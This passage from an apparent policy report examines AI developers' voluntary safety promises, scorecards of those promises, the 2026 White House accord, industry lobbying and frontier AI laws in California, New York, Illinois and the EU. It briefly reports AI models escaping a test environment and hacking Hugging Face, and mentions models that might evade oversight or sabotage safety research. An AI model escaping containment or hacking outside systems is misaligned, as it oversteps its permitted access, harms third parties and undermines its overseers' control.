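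Anthropic itself linked its conduct to the prospect of regulation in February 2026, when it abandoned its promise to pause development if it could not make a model safe enough. It said three problems together made the old policy unworkable: tests could not clearly establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone, and there was "an anti-regulatory political climate". In 2023, Anthropic had hoped that governments would be helping to coordinate the response by the time models became very dangerous.

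This is the most direct evidence in the record that expectations about law affect a developer's promises. Regulation of Anthropic was increasing, but the company had given up on a much stronger law than the ones it was preparing to obey. SB 53 had just become binding, New York had passed the RAISE Act, and European enforcement was six months away. Those laws mostly require developers to assess and describe their risks. None would have made Anthropic's rivals pause, or protect their models against the most capable governments.

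There are reasons to discount the explanation. A company in a commercial race benefits from dropping a promise to pause, and would rather blame the political climate than its competitors' sales. Williams and Freund describe another motive. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to admit it. They also doubted that the company would ever have paused. Zvi is harsher, concluding in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic is basically giving up on hard barriers to releasing models.

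Anthropic weakened its promises about future models but kept every safeguard already in place. The most demanding security standard for future models is now a recommendation to the whole industry. If Anthropic's explanation is right, a serious chance of a strong federal law should lead it to restore some of those promises. The revised FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act have now created that chance, so the next few versions of the policy will provide evidence for or against the explanation.

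### Disclosure, testing, security and release decisions

Most of the changes that developers plausibly made in response to a legal deadline are disclosures. The two compliance frameworks mainly describe how a company manages risk, and much of Google's April revision explains its existing process in more detail.

In its new Risk Reports, Anthropic assesses the overall danger from its public models every three to six months, and from internal models if they pose significant additional risk. It presents the reports as a voluntary replacement for its older promises, but Williams and Freund observe that the contents broadly match the quarterly summaries that SB 53 requires and the reports that developers owe under the EU Code. Once a company has to prepare that analysis for regulators, publishing a version of it takes little extra work. The law may therefore have contributed to Anthropic's decision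 to publish the reports, even though it does not require publication.

There is less sign of change in testing. The best example of a change is Google's new "tracked" levels, which trigger an assessment before a model becomes severely dangerous. One of these levels covers models that might evade basic oversight, and for those Google will also periodically assess risky uses inside the company.

The Code is most specific about outside testing, but the developers' documents are vague about it. The Code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before its release. OpenAI writes that it "may" seek input from independent evaluators, and Google writes that it may involve outsiders where appropriate. Neither specifies a number of days. Both may do more in practice. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* cites the company's work with the American and British government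 institutes that test AI models, but OpenAI could have arranged that without any European rule.

The largest documented improvement in safeguards happened before any of these laws applied. In May 2025 Anthropic began using stricter protections, including classifiers that block requests for help with biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic attributes these protections to its voluntary policy. Drafts of the EU Code were circulating by then, so a legal motive is possible, but the company had set itself the requirement in 2023. Google's stronger security level is a more plausible effect of regulation, if it led to new defences and not just a new description.

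Release decisions seem to have changed least. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex a month after SB 53 became binding, relying on a contested reading of its own rules. Eight weeks after the law became binding, Anthropic removed its promise to pause. OpenAI's compliance document applies mainly to models it has released, and only in some cases to those it uses internally. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without triggering any disclosure rule, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

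## Audits of safety promises AI developers made to governments

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight safety promises to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Congress had enacted no law on frontier AI, and the companies faced no penalty for breaking their promises. They said they intended to keep the promises until regulations covering the same issues came into force.

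That clause presents the promises as a stopgap until a law takes effect, whereas a company that wants to forestall a law hopes its promise will take the law's place. President Biden's executive order made some of the promises mandatory for a time, but the promises lasted longer than the order. The clause does not specify who decides whether a regulation covers the same issues. A company could now argue that SB 53, which covers the security of unreleased model weights, has replaced its promise on that subject.

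### Scoring the 2023 promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect threats from its own staff. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met.

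The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The table gives the average for each promise.

| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Label AI-made audio and images | 92% |
| Publish what models can do, their limits and their test results | 64% |
| Research the risks to society | 55% |
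| Share information on risks with companies and governments | 53% |
| Have staff and outsiders attack models to find dangers (red-teaming) | 35% |
| Help with problems such as climate change and cancer | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect unreleased model weights | 17% |

The highest and lowest averages are both somewhat misleading. Companies that make no audio or images automatically got full marks for labelling, while the eight that do make them averaged 84%. The average for protecting model weights includes companies that largely do not develop models and so have little to protect. Six of the largest developers, all members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, earned 8 of their 18 possible points on weights (44%), which is still poor for a promise about preventing theft of the most dangerous models. Only Anthropic had documented a programme to detect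 insider threats.

Companies did best on promises that suited their business. All 16 had described what their models can do, which also helps advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had documented red-teaming for every danger named in the promise, and only they had agreements giving a government institute access to their models. European paper makers had similarly kept the promises that were profitable to keep.

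The wording of the promises made them hard to score. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, and initially agreed on 76% of them. Random answers would agree about half the time, so the wording left a lot of room for interpretation. The whole team then settled the disagreements by discussion.

### When missing evidence means a broken promise

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public proof. Only one of the eight promises was to publish anything, so a company could have fulfilled the other seven without publishing proof. It may have good reasons for not doing so, because a detailed account of how it guards its model weights could help a thief, and it may have no right to disclose what it has told a government in confidence. Two companies with equally good security could therefore get different scores because only one of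 them wrote about it.

A point is also weak evidence that a company kept its promise. Wang and colleagues chose to give one for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company did other things that worked against the promise. For example, the companies had promised to protect children, without saying how. Meta got the point for working with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting the exploitation of children there.

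Companies' own accounts also don't establish whether they kept their promises. Meta said that publishing material about its models fulfilled its promise to share information, but the researchers gave credit only for sharing information that was not already public.

The 53% therefore measures what companies disclosed, and the share of promises they kept could be higher or lower. Wang and colleagues recommend that future promises name a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They also recommend that companies publish a progress report, perhaps after six months.

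The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are easier to check on one point, because signatories promised to publish a safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six signatories that had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Mistral has since signed the EU's Code of Practice, whose safety chapter requires the companies it covers to give the regulator a framework.

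### How strong the Seoul frameworks are

Twelve signatories published frameworks, and the study by the research organisation SaferAI scored them against 65 criteria. A framework got 0% on a criterion it did not mention, 50% for a decent description with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. Firm commitments scored higher than statements that the company "may consider" something.

Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Meta got 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8%. The median was 18%.

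These scores don't measure the same thing as the White House study. SaferAI took its criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop risk management, and the Seoul signatories never promised to meet that standard. A score of 18% therefore means that a company's framework commits it to little by those industries' standards, not that the company kept 18% of its promises.

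A fairer comparison is with what other AI companies have already written. A company that adopted the highest-scoring provision among the twelve on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, which includes audits and who can overrule the chief executive, where the best provisions added up to 75% and the median was 20%. Banks and airlines solved most of these problems long ago, so AI companies probably lack the will to adopt the solutions. The best provisions on risk analysis added up to only 39%, which suggests that nobody yet knows how to analyse risk well.

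Some of the best provisions may be easier to write than to carry out. Companies outside the five leading developers got the top score on 16 of the 65 criteria, and Stelling and colleagues point out that such companies may face less pressure to do what their documents say. One of them, G42 of the United Arab Emirates, came third overall with 24% and scored highest on outside audits, but SaferAI had helped to write its framework.

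The frameworks are often vaguest about the hardest decisions. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining, in terms an outsider could check, how much risk they would accept. Most used phrases such as "as appropriate" to describe when they would pause development. Several measured the danger of their own models against competitors' models, so if one company lowers its standards, the others can follow without breaking their promises.

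Companies may not keep even clear promises. xAI committed in its framework to sharing the results of its safety tests, but released Grok 4 without the usual document reporting them. This did not affect xAI's score, because the study scored only the frameworks.

Other indexes rank the companies differently because they measure different things. The AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, uses 33 indicators in six areas and rates Google DeepMind above Meta. AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI put Meta a point ahead, because Meta's framework specifies more threat scenarios and Google's relies more on discretionary wording. The Foundation Model Transparency Index has 100 indicators, ranging from the data a company used to its model's effects on society, and a company could do well on many of them without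 promising anything about catastrophic risk.

### The White House accord of September 2026

The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, came at the end of a month in which federal legislation first looked likely and then stalled. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. Four days later, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would place a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by the morning of 29 September and that it was unclear whether senators could introduce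 any bipartisan bill before the November elections.

Six companies signed the accord that day. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which both signed the 2023 promises, are not among them.

The accord asks each company for four layers of control:

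1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

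The accord creates no legal duty or penalty. According to Mascellino, it mentions future law only as something that might eventually be sensible. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

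On the same day, a Republican senator blocked a bill that would have made some of this compulsory. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, had asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can stop (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026). The bill would have created an AI Safety Board with power to set enforceable standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in immediate danger.

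Senator Ted Cruz objected to Warner's bill, saying it gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department. He also wanted federal standards to address the patchwork of state laws, and he was working with colleagues from both parties on his own bill on catastrophic risk. The Senate never voted on Warner's bill, so Cruz's objection is little evidence of how many senators supported it.

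There is better evidence that the accord made a law seem less urgent to some politicians. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, resisted calls for regulation after meeting the executives at the White House. Speaking to reporters, he committed to no legislation and instead praised the industry's statement of principles. This is consistent with experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, in which voluntary programmes made officials less likely to seek strict rules. The effect was limited, though, since by early December members of Congress had strengthened one bill and proposed two more.

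### From promises to dates

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, 65 days after the signing, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. At that meeting they agreed to the 31 December deadline for hiring an external auditor. Stan lists the other dates they agreed to:

| Date | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
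| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the board committee |

These are the first signs of implementation. They also improve on the 2023 promises, because anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor. The wording is weakest for the board, because companies "will aim to" have the committee meet, according to the statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

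Oddly, each company must hire its auditor a month before it needs any standards for the auditor to check. Each company will also write those standards itself. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the plan for technical controls is the only document with a publication deadline. Anyone who tries to score the accord in 2028 could face the same lack of public evidence as the researchers who scored the 2023 promises.

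If the companies do follow through on the accord, they will have to do more than their frameworks required. In the SaferAI study, OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia scored zero on internal audit, and none of the six signatories scored above 25%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic scored above 10% for having a board committee that oversees risk. Anthropic had already promised an outside review about once a year, but only of whether it followed its own procedures. The accord's auditors are supposed to judge whether the controls work, which is much harder.

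A larger group signed a looser set of promises, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, in Paris on 9 November. The signatories were six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

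### Whether a threat of law produced the promises

In the 2023 scores, the seven companies that signed first, in July, averaged 69%, while the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. This gap could look like the effect of political pressure, because the White House had approached the most prominent developers first, and they might have felt the threat of regulation most.

Inflection AI's score counts against this explanation, because the company signed in July but scored 37%, below the average of the September group. The other six July signatories, which are the members of the Frontier Model Forum, averaged 74%. High scores therefore seem to be associated more with being a large, established developer than with signing early. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises already fitted the first group's business better. That would be a selection effect like the one that made the 33/50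 programme look more effective than it was.

The study has no comparison group, because every company in it had signed, and nobody scored the same companies before July 2023. The score would still be 53% if the companies had done these things only because customers wanted them or rivals were doing them.

The accord offers a slightly better test because Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it. A researcher could compare how their audits change during 2027 with how the signatories' audits change. But Microsoft and Amazon also face a possible federal law, so, as with the pollution programmes, the comparison would measure only the effect of signing.

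To measure the effect of a threat of regulation, researchers need to compare promises made when the threat was stronger with promises made when it was weaker. The accord is a single event with several possible explanations. The companies may have signed it to stop the Senate draft, but talks on the draft had already stalled by then, and some developers may have liked the part that overrode state laws. The summer's hacking incidents and an invitation from the president also gave them reasons to promise better controls.

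SaferAI's scores allow one small comparison over time, because Google and xAI rewrote their frameworks during the study, just after the EU duties began and just before Newsom signed SB 53. The scores fell on several criteria, whereas they should have risen if approaching laws made promises stronger. xAI replaced "would" with "may" throughout and dropped its commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google removed the number from a danger threshold it had defined as AI that speeds up AI research to, for example, twice its recent pace. It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function".

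We would expect this if lawyers were removing specific promises before a court could enforce them. But two companies are weak evidence, and Google strengthened its framework in other ways at the same time. Stelling and colleagues also warn that a company can simplify its public document while improving its internal practice. An outside evaluator with access to the company could find out whether its practice had improved, but no company promises in any of the twelve frameworks to let evaluators publish their findings without interference.

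## The record of AI developers' lobbying on coming rules

AI developers were spending more than ever on lobbying Congress while they made voluntary promises to the White House. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, according to the watchdog POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. That was 61% more than a year earlier and 23% more than in the previous quarter. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

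The drafts of a law are better evidence of what a company wanted than its lobbying total, which shows only how much it spent. Anyone can compare the drafts to see which duties were removed, and sometimes a letter or public statement shows who objected to those duties.

### Lobbying budgets

Anthropic spent $1.6 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, up from $360,000 a year earlier, and OpenAI's spending rose from $560,000 to $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Meta spent $7.1 million in that quarter. Its spending fell to $5.9 million in the third quarter, still the most of any big technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

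The rise in lobbying at OpenAI and Anthropic fits the formal models' prediction that lobbying can increase when a law becomes more likely. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, about half of them meant to reduce harm from AI. But both companies were also growing quickly and had other business in Washington. Anthropic was in court with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models. Its second-quarter lobbying covered export controls and cybersecurity as well as safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

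Adding up companies' spending can also combine money spent on opposite sides. POGO reports that some companies favour more oversight, although Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told it that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". The election spending described below contradicts his claim more directly.

The companies' total spending is also uncertain. POGO's percentages imply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $3.17 million. It also reports that Anthropic spent nearly $2 million and Nvidia spent less than that, so the total for all three cannot be much more than $5 million. The two counts may treat payments to outside lobbying firms differently.

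A bigger problem is that federal disclosures leave out lobbying in Sacramento, Albany, Springfield and Brussels, where lawmakers wrote the existing frontier AI laws. A company could have spent heavily to weaken California's SB 53, and none of that spending would appear in its federal total.

### Election money

AI companies, executives and investors also funded election campaigns. Much of the money went through super PACs, American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in donations to super PACs and to groups that do not have to name their donors.

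Two rival networks dominated. The figures below come from Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*; Sledge (2026), *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*; and an article posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

| Network | What it wants | Some named donors | Money raised, by its own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light regulation, and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | $125 million by the end of 2025 |
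| Public First | Stronger safeguards | Anthropic ($20 million, to the non-profit arm); its chief executive Dario Amodei ($1 million) | $80 million by the end of June 2026, for the non-profit arm |

Anthropic required the non-profit, Public First Action, to spend the gift on educating the public about AI policy, not on elections. The gift can still help the group campaign, because it frees up other money for elections. Anthropic is the group's only disclosed donor, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), so outsiders cannot tell who gave most of the $80 million.

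Meta set up its own committees. An online tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, lists $45 million in one and $20 million in another, both dormant, and only $1.9 million in spending. Money in reserve can still influence a legislator who knows about it, and a researcher who counts only spending would miss that influence.

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act who ran for Congress. In the Democratic primary in June, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence that voters rejected regulation. The spending against Bores could still discourage other state legislators, who have now seen that writing an AI safety law can bring $8 million of hostile advertising. That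 effect would be hard to measure, because researchers cannot count bills that are never introduced.

According to Stan, AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, and most of the Republicans either network backed in the closest races lost. Sledge calculates that contested general-election races received only 5% of the groups' direct spending. Much of the rest of the general-election money went to safe seats, where the favoured candidate would probably have won anyway, so a network's win rate is a poor measure of its influence. In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

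Researchers had catalogued more than 175 of these groups' ads by August, and most did not discuss AI, the Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online ad campaigns. One ad praised a Democrat in Utah for fighting Trump's MAGA movement, while another praised a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". The groups were apparently trying to win allies in both parties rather than to persuade voters about regulation.

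Some of the money is also hard to trace. Leading the Future moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's investigation. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

### The EU AI Act in 2022 and 2023

Developers were lobbying over general-purpose AI before ChatGPT's release. In September 2022 OpenAI argued in a paper to European officials that its language model GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. Time magazine published the paper the following June. Some officials had wanted to apply the AI Act's high-risk duties to any general-purpose system that someone could put to a high-risk use. The final Act instead gives general-purpose models separate, lighter duties.

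OpenAI got what it wanted on this point, but Google and Microsoft had made similar arguments, so nobody can credit the result to one company. There was also a reasonable case for the change, because the high-risk rules deal with specific uses, such as screening job applicants, and fit badly with a model that people can use for almost anything.

During 2023 OpenAI was also publicly calling for governments to license the most powerful models, according to CSIS. These positions can be consistent, since a company may sincerely want strict rules for dangerous future models and light ones for the products it already sells. But the strict rules would not yet have burdened OpenAI, while the light ones helped it immediately.

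In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing the draft EU AI Act's binding duties for foundation models with codes of conduct. The developers Mistral, of France, and Aleph Alpha, of Germany, had pressed for lighter rules, and their governments hoped they would become national champions. The negotiators kept binding duties but worded them broadly and left the detail to the later Code of Practice, so lobbying continued over the Code.

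### Duties that disappeared from the drafts

The table compares earlier and later versions of four texts, using CSIS's analysis except where the paragraphs below add other facts.

| Text | Duty in an earlier version | Later version | Who objected | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, then SB 53 | Be able to shut a model down completely | No such duty | AI developers, among others | The duty went further than European lawmakers had considered |
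| SB 53, July 2025 and final | Hire an outside evaluator | Disclose whether the company used one | The technology industry | Few qualified evaluators |
| RAISE Act, first and signed versions | Hire an outside evaluator; protect whistleblowers | Disclose use of an evaluator; no whistleblower clause | Opponents of mandatory audits | The governor wanted to match California |
| EU Code of Practice | Use outside evaluators | Still required, with wider exemptions | The industry | The AI Act itself allows internal evaluation |

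OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, the California AI bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. CSIS calls the requirement that developers be able to shut down their models one of the bill's most controversial provisions. Experts told CSIS that even strong European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome, so lawmakers could have dropped parts of it for that reason rather than because of lobbying.

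Newsom said he vetoed SB 1047 because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. That reason does little to explain the law that followed, SB 53, which did much more to meet the industry's objections than his. SB 53 also covers only the largest models, and it exempts smaller companies. Legislators even removed a clause that told the attorney general to propose a way of covering smaller developers if they became dangerous.

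The expert report that Newsom commissioned, published in June 2025, proposed third-party evaluations, but the final text of SB 53 similarly dropped this requirement. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the law to lobbying by the technology industry. A shortage of evaluators might instead explain the change, but Illinois dealt with that by delaying its audit duty until 2028, and California could have done the same.

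Two requests are easier to trace to a named company. In July 2024 Anthropic asked California state senator Scott Wiener to remove a planned state agency from his bill, SB 1047, and to stop the state from punishing developers before a model had caused harm. The next month Wiener removed the agency and narrowed the penalties. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency, which would let them satisfy the state without separate state duties.

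In New York, the bill that legislators passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final law lowered these limits to $1 million and $3 million. An effort to align the act with California's SB 53 would explain many of the changes Governor Hochul negotiated, including some that made it stricter. The final act covers loss of control over AI, lowers the threshold for a catastrophic incident from 100 deaths to 50, and requires a report within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Lobbyists who only wanted a weaker law would not have asked for these stricter terms. But matching California also benefited developers, who had long complained about inconsistent state rules.

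Cost is a weaker explanation for the missing whistleblower clause, because such protections are cheap. CSIS considers their removal a missed opportunity. New York already had a general law protecting employees who report public dangers, so legislators may have thought a second one unnecessary.

Europe's final Code lets a developer skip the outside evaluator if it cannot find adequate experts or if its model is similar to one already considered safe. Companies had argued that mandatory outside evaluation went beyond the AI Act. The objection had some merit, since the Act requires evaluation without specifying who must do it. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who chaired the Code's working group on technical risk mitigation, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework". The exemption for missing experts could become a loophole for companies that make little effort to find them.

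Requirements for outside evaluation became weaker in California, New York and Europe, and the same few companies were involved in all three places. Together, these changes make it likely that developers resisted this duty in particular, although each has a plausible innocent explanation. The developers' own safety frameworks are also vague about outside evaluation.

### Whether the laws copied existing practice

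CSIS found that the strictest state bills failed while those that matched industry practice became law. One could test this by comparing the state laws with the Seoul commitments, which leading developers made in May 2024, before any of these laws passed.

| Duty | Seoul commitments | SB 53 | RAISE Act as signed | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
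| Protect model weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report serious incidents to the state | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Protect whistleblowers | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hire an outside evaluator | Optional | Optional | Optional | Required |
| Be able to shut a model down completely | No | No | No | No |

The finding holds well for the central duty, the safety framework, and for the shutdown power, which no state adopted. It holds less well for incident reports, which all three states require although the companies had not promised them. The clearest exception is the Illinois audit duty. Governor Pritzker signed it into law in July 2026, three months after Anthropic restricted its Mythos model because of its hacking abilities, which renewed official concern about AI. Three laws are too few to show whether Illinois is an oddity or states had become more willing to go beyond current practice.

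CSIS also measured the bills against the transparency framework that Anthropic had proposed to legislators, which further complicates the comparison. If a law resembles that framework, lawmakers may have copied what the industry was doing, but they may also have followed what one company asked for.

CSIS prefers a third explanation, which it calls coevolution. The same companies, academics and campaign groups advised several governments at once. Bengio supported SB 1047 before working on the EU Code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was vice-chair of the Code's transparency group and co-wrote the report for Newsom. Most American state bills take their computing threshold from Biden's 2023 executive order. A company and a legislature could therefore adopt the same idea from the same adviser without either copying the other.

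Early compliance looks more impressive than it is when lobbying has brought a law closer to what developers already do. Suppose a bill contains ten duties and a developer already performs seven. If the bill passes unchanged, the developer meets 70% of the law's duties on the day it passes and must add three. If lobbying first removes two of those three, the developer meets seven of eight duties, or 88%, and must add only one, even though its conduct is the same.

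High compliance before a rule binds can thus be a sign of successful lobbying. Early compliance is evidence that the coming rule changed behavior only for duties that developers did not already perform when lawmakers proposed them. These include the incident reports in SB 53 and the yearly audit in Illinois.

### Developers that asked for regulation

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. It said that it would have preferred a federal law but that AI would advance before Washington agreed on one. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed. It was the first major developer to call for changes to the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

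In July, two of OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents days later. None of these incidents triggered the disclosure rules in California's SB 53, and OpenAI disclosed its own voluntarily. After the hack, OpenAI asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, so that developers would have to monitor them for serious incidents. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development, to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls.

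The proposed definition of a serious incident covers only model conduct that could both bypass an outside organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. It would include the Hugging Face hack, but not a model that escaped its test environment without threatening anyone's data, or one that sabotaged safety research inside OpenAI.

A developer might make such requests because it is concerned about the risk, wants to repair its reputation or hopes to gain an advantage over rivals. For OpenAI, repairing its reputation best fits the timing. The company had just had an embarrassing accident, and asking for a law let it appear responsible while presenting the accident as the result of a gap in the rules. But the accident could also have changed what its staff believed about the risk. It led the company to begin rewriting its own safety rules, which a purely cosmetic response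 would not have required. Advantage over rivals is a less convincing motive, since Anthropic and Meta had had similar incidents and OpenAI would also have to obey the new law.

Endorsing SB 53 committed Anthropic to few changes, because the company already did most of what the law requires. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to capture regulators. But SB 53 exempts smaller companies, which would normally be hurt most by a rule that large companies write for themselves. The law could still be harder on xAI or Meta than on Anthropic. Anthropic evidently considers itself covered, since it wrote a compliance framework for SB 53, although CSIS found only three models above the law's threshold as of May 2026, all from OpenAI and xAI. CSIS used estimates of training compute from the research group Epoch AI, and many developers do not publish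 the actual figures.

A company gives better evidence of sincerity when it spends money on a position that does not obviously help it. Anthropic's $20 million gift to Public First Action comes closest. The gift was more than five times what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, and it put the company in open conflict with an administration that opposes strict state laws. But Anthropic promotes itself to customers and potential employees partly on safety, so the gift may also have been good marketing.

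Some people who want regulation are suspicious of Anthropic too. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, reported that the leak of an AI bill the company had drafted caused a backlash in October 2026 and put the company on the defensive. A company can support a law and also want to write it, as DuPont did with the ozone treaty.

### The push for federal preemption

The industry and its allies in Washington have tried repeatedly to get federal preemption of state AI laws.

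| Date | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, in a budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | Executive order creating a task force to challenge state laws and threatening some federal broadband money | In force, but it cannot repeal a state law |
| March 2026 | White House proposal for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Congress has not enacted it |
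| June 2026 | Draft Great American AI Act, with a three-year freeze | Became the FRONTIER Act |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, barring new state duties on safety disclosure, audits and incident reports | Sponsor changed the clause in November |
| September 2026 | Senate draft overriding state AI laws | Talks stalled |

The history of the votes and the executive order comes from Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). CCIA, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue it expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

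CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. That is a strong argument for preempting state AI laws in general, but a weaker one for preempting those on frontier safety, because California, New York and Illinois have built on the same template. If states keep copying one another, developers will need much the same framework everywhere, and preemption would mainly spare them the requirements that go further in particular states, such as the Illinois audits.

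The June draft would have required frontier developers to undergo audits twice a year in exchange for the freeze, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. A safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Companies and the groups they fund disagree about preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws. Leading the Future wants a national rulebook that would do this. Public First Action opposes federal efforts to freeze state laws "without adequate federal safeguards" (WYSU, 2026), so it could accept a freeze in exchange for a strong enough federal law. Anthropic has taken a similar position, asking for federal rules while supporting state ones in the meantime.

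In August, OpenAI asked California for an amendment to strengthen state law. Meanwhile, its president, Greg Brockman, was among the largest donors to Leading the Future, a network that wants to override such laws. Brockman's donations are personal and do not commit the company, but if the network had succeeded, the amendment OpenAI requested might never have taken effect.

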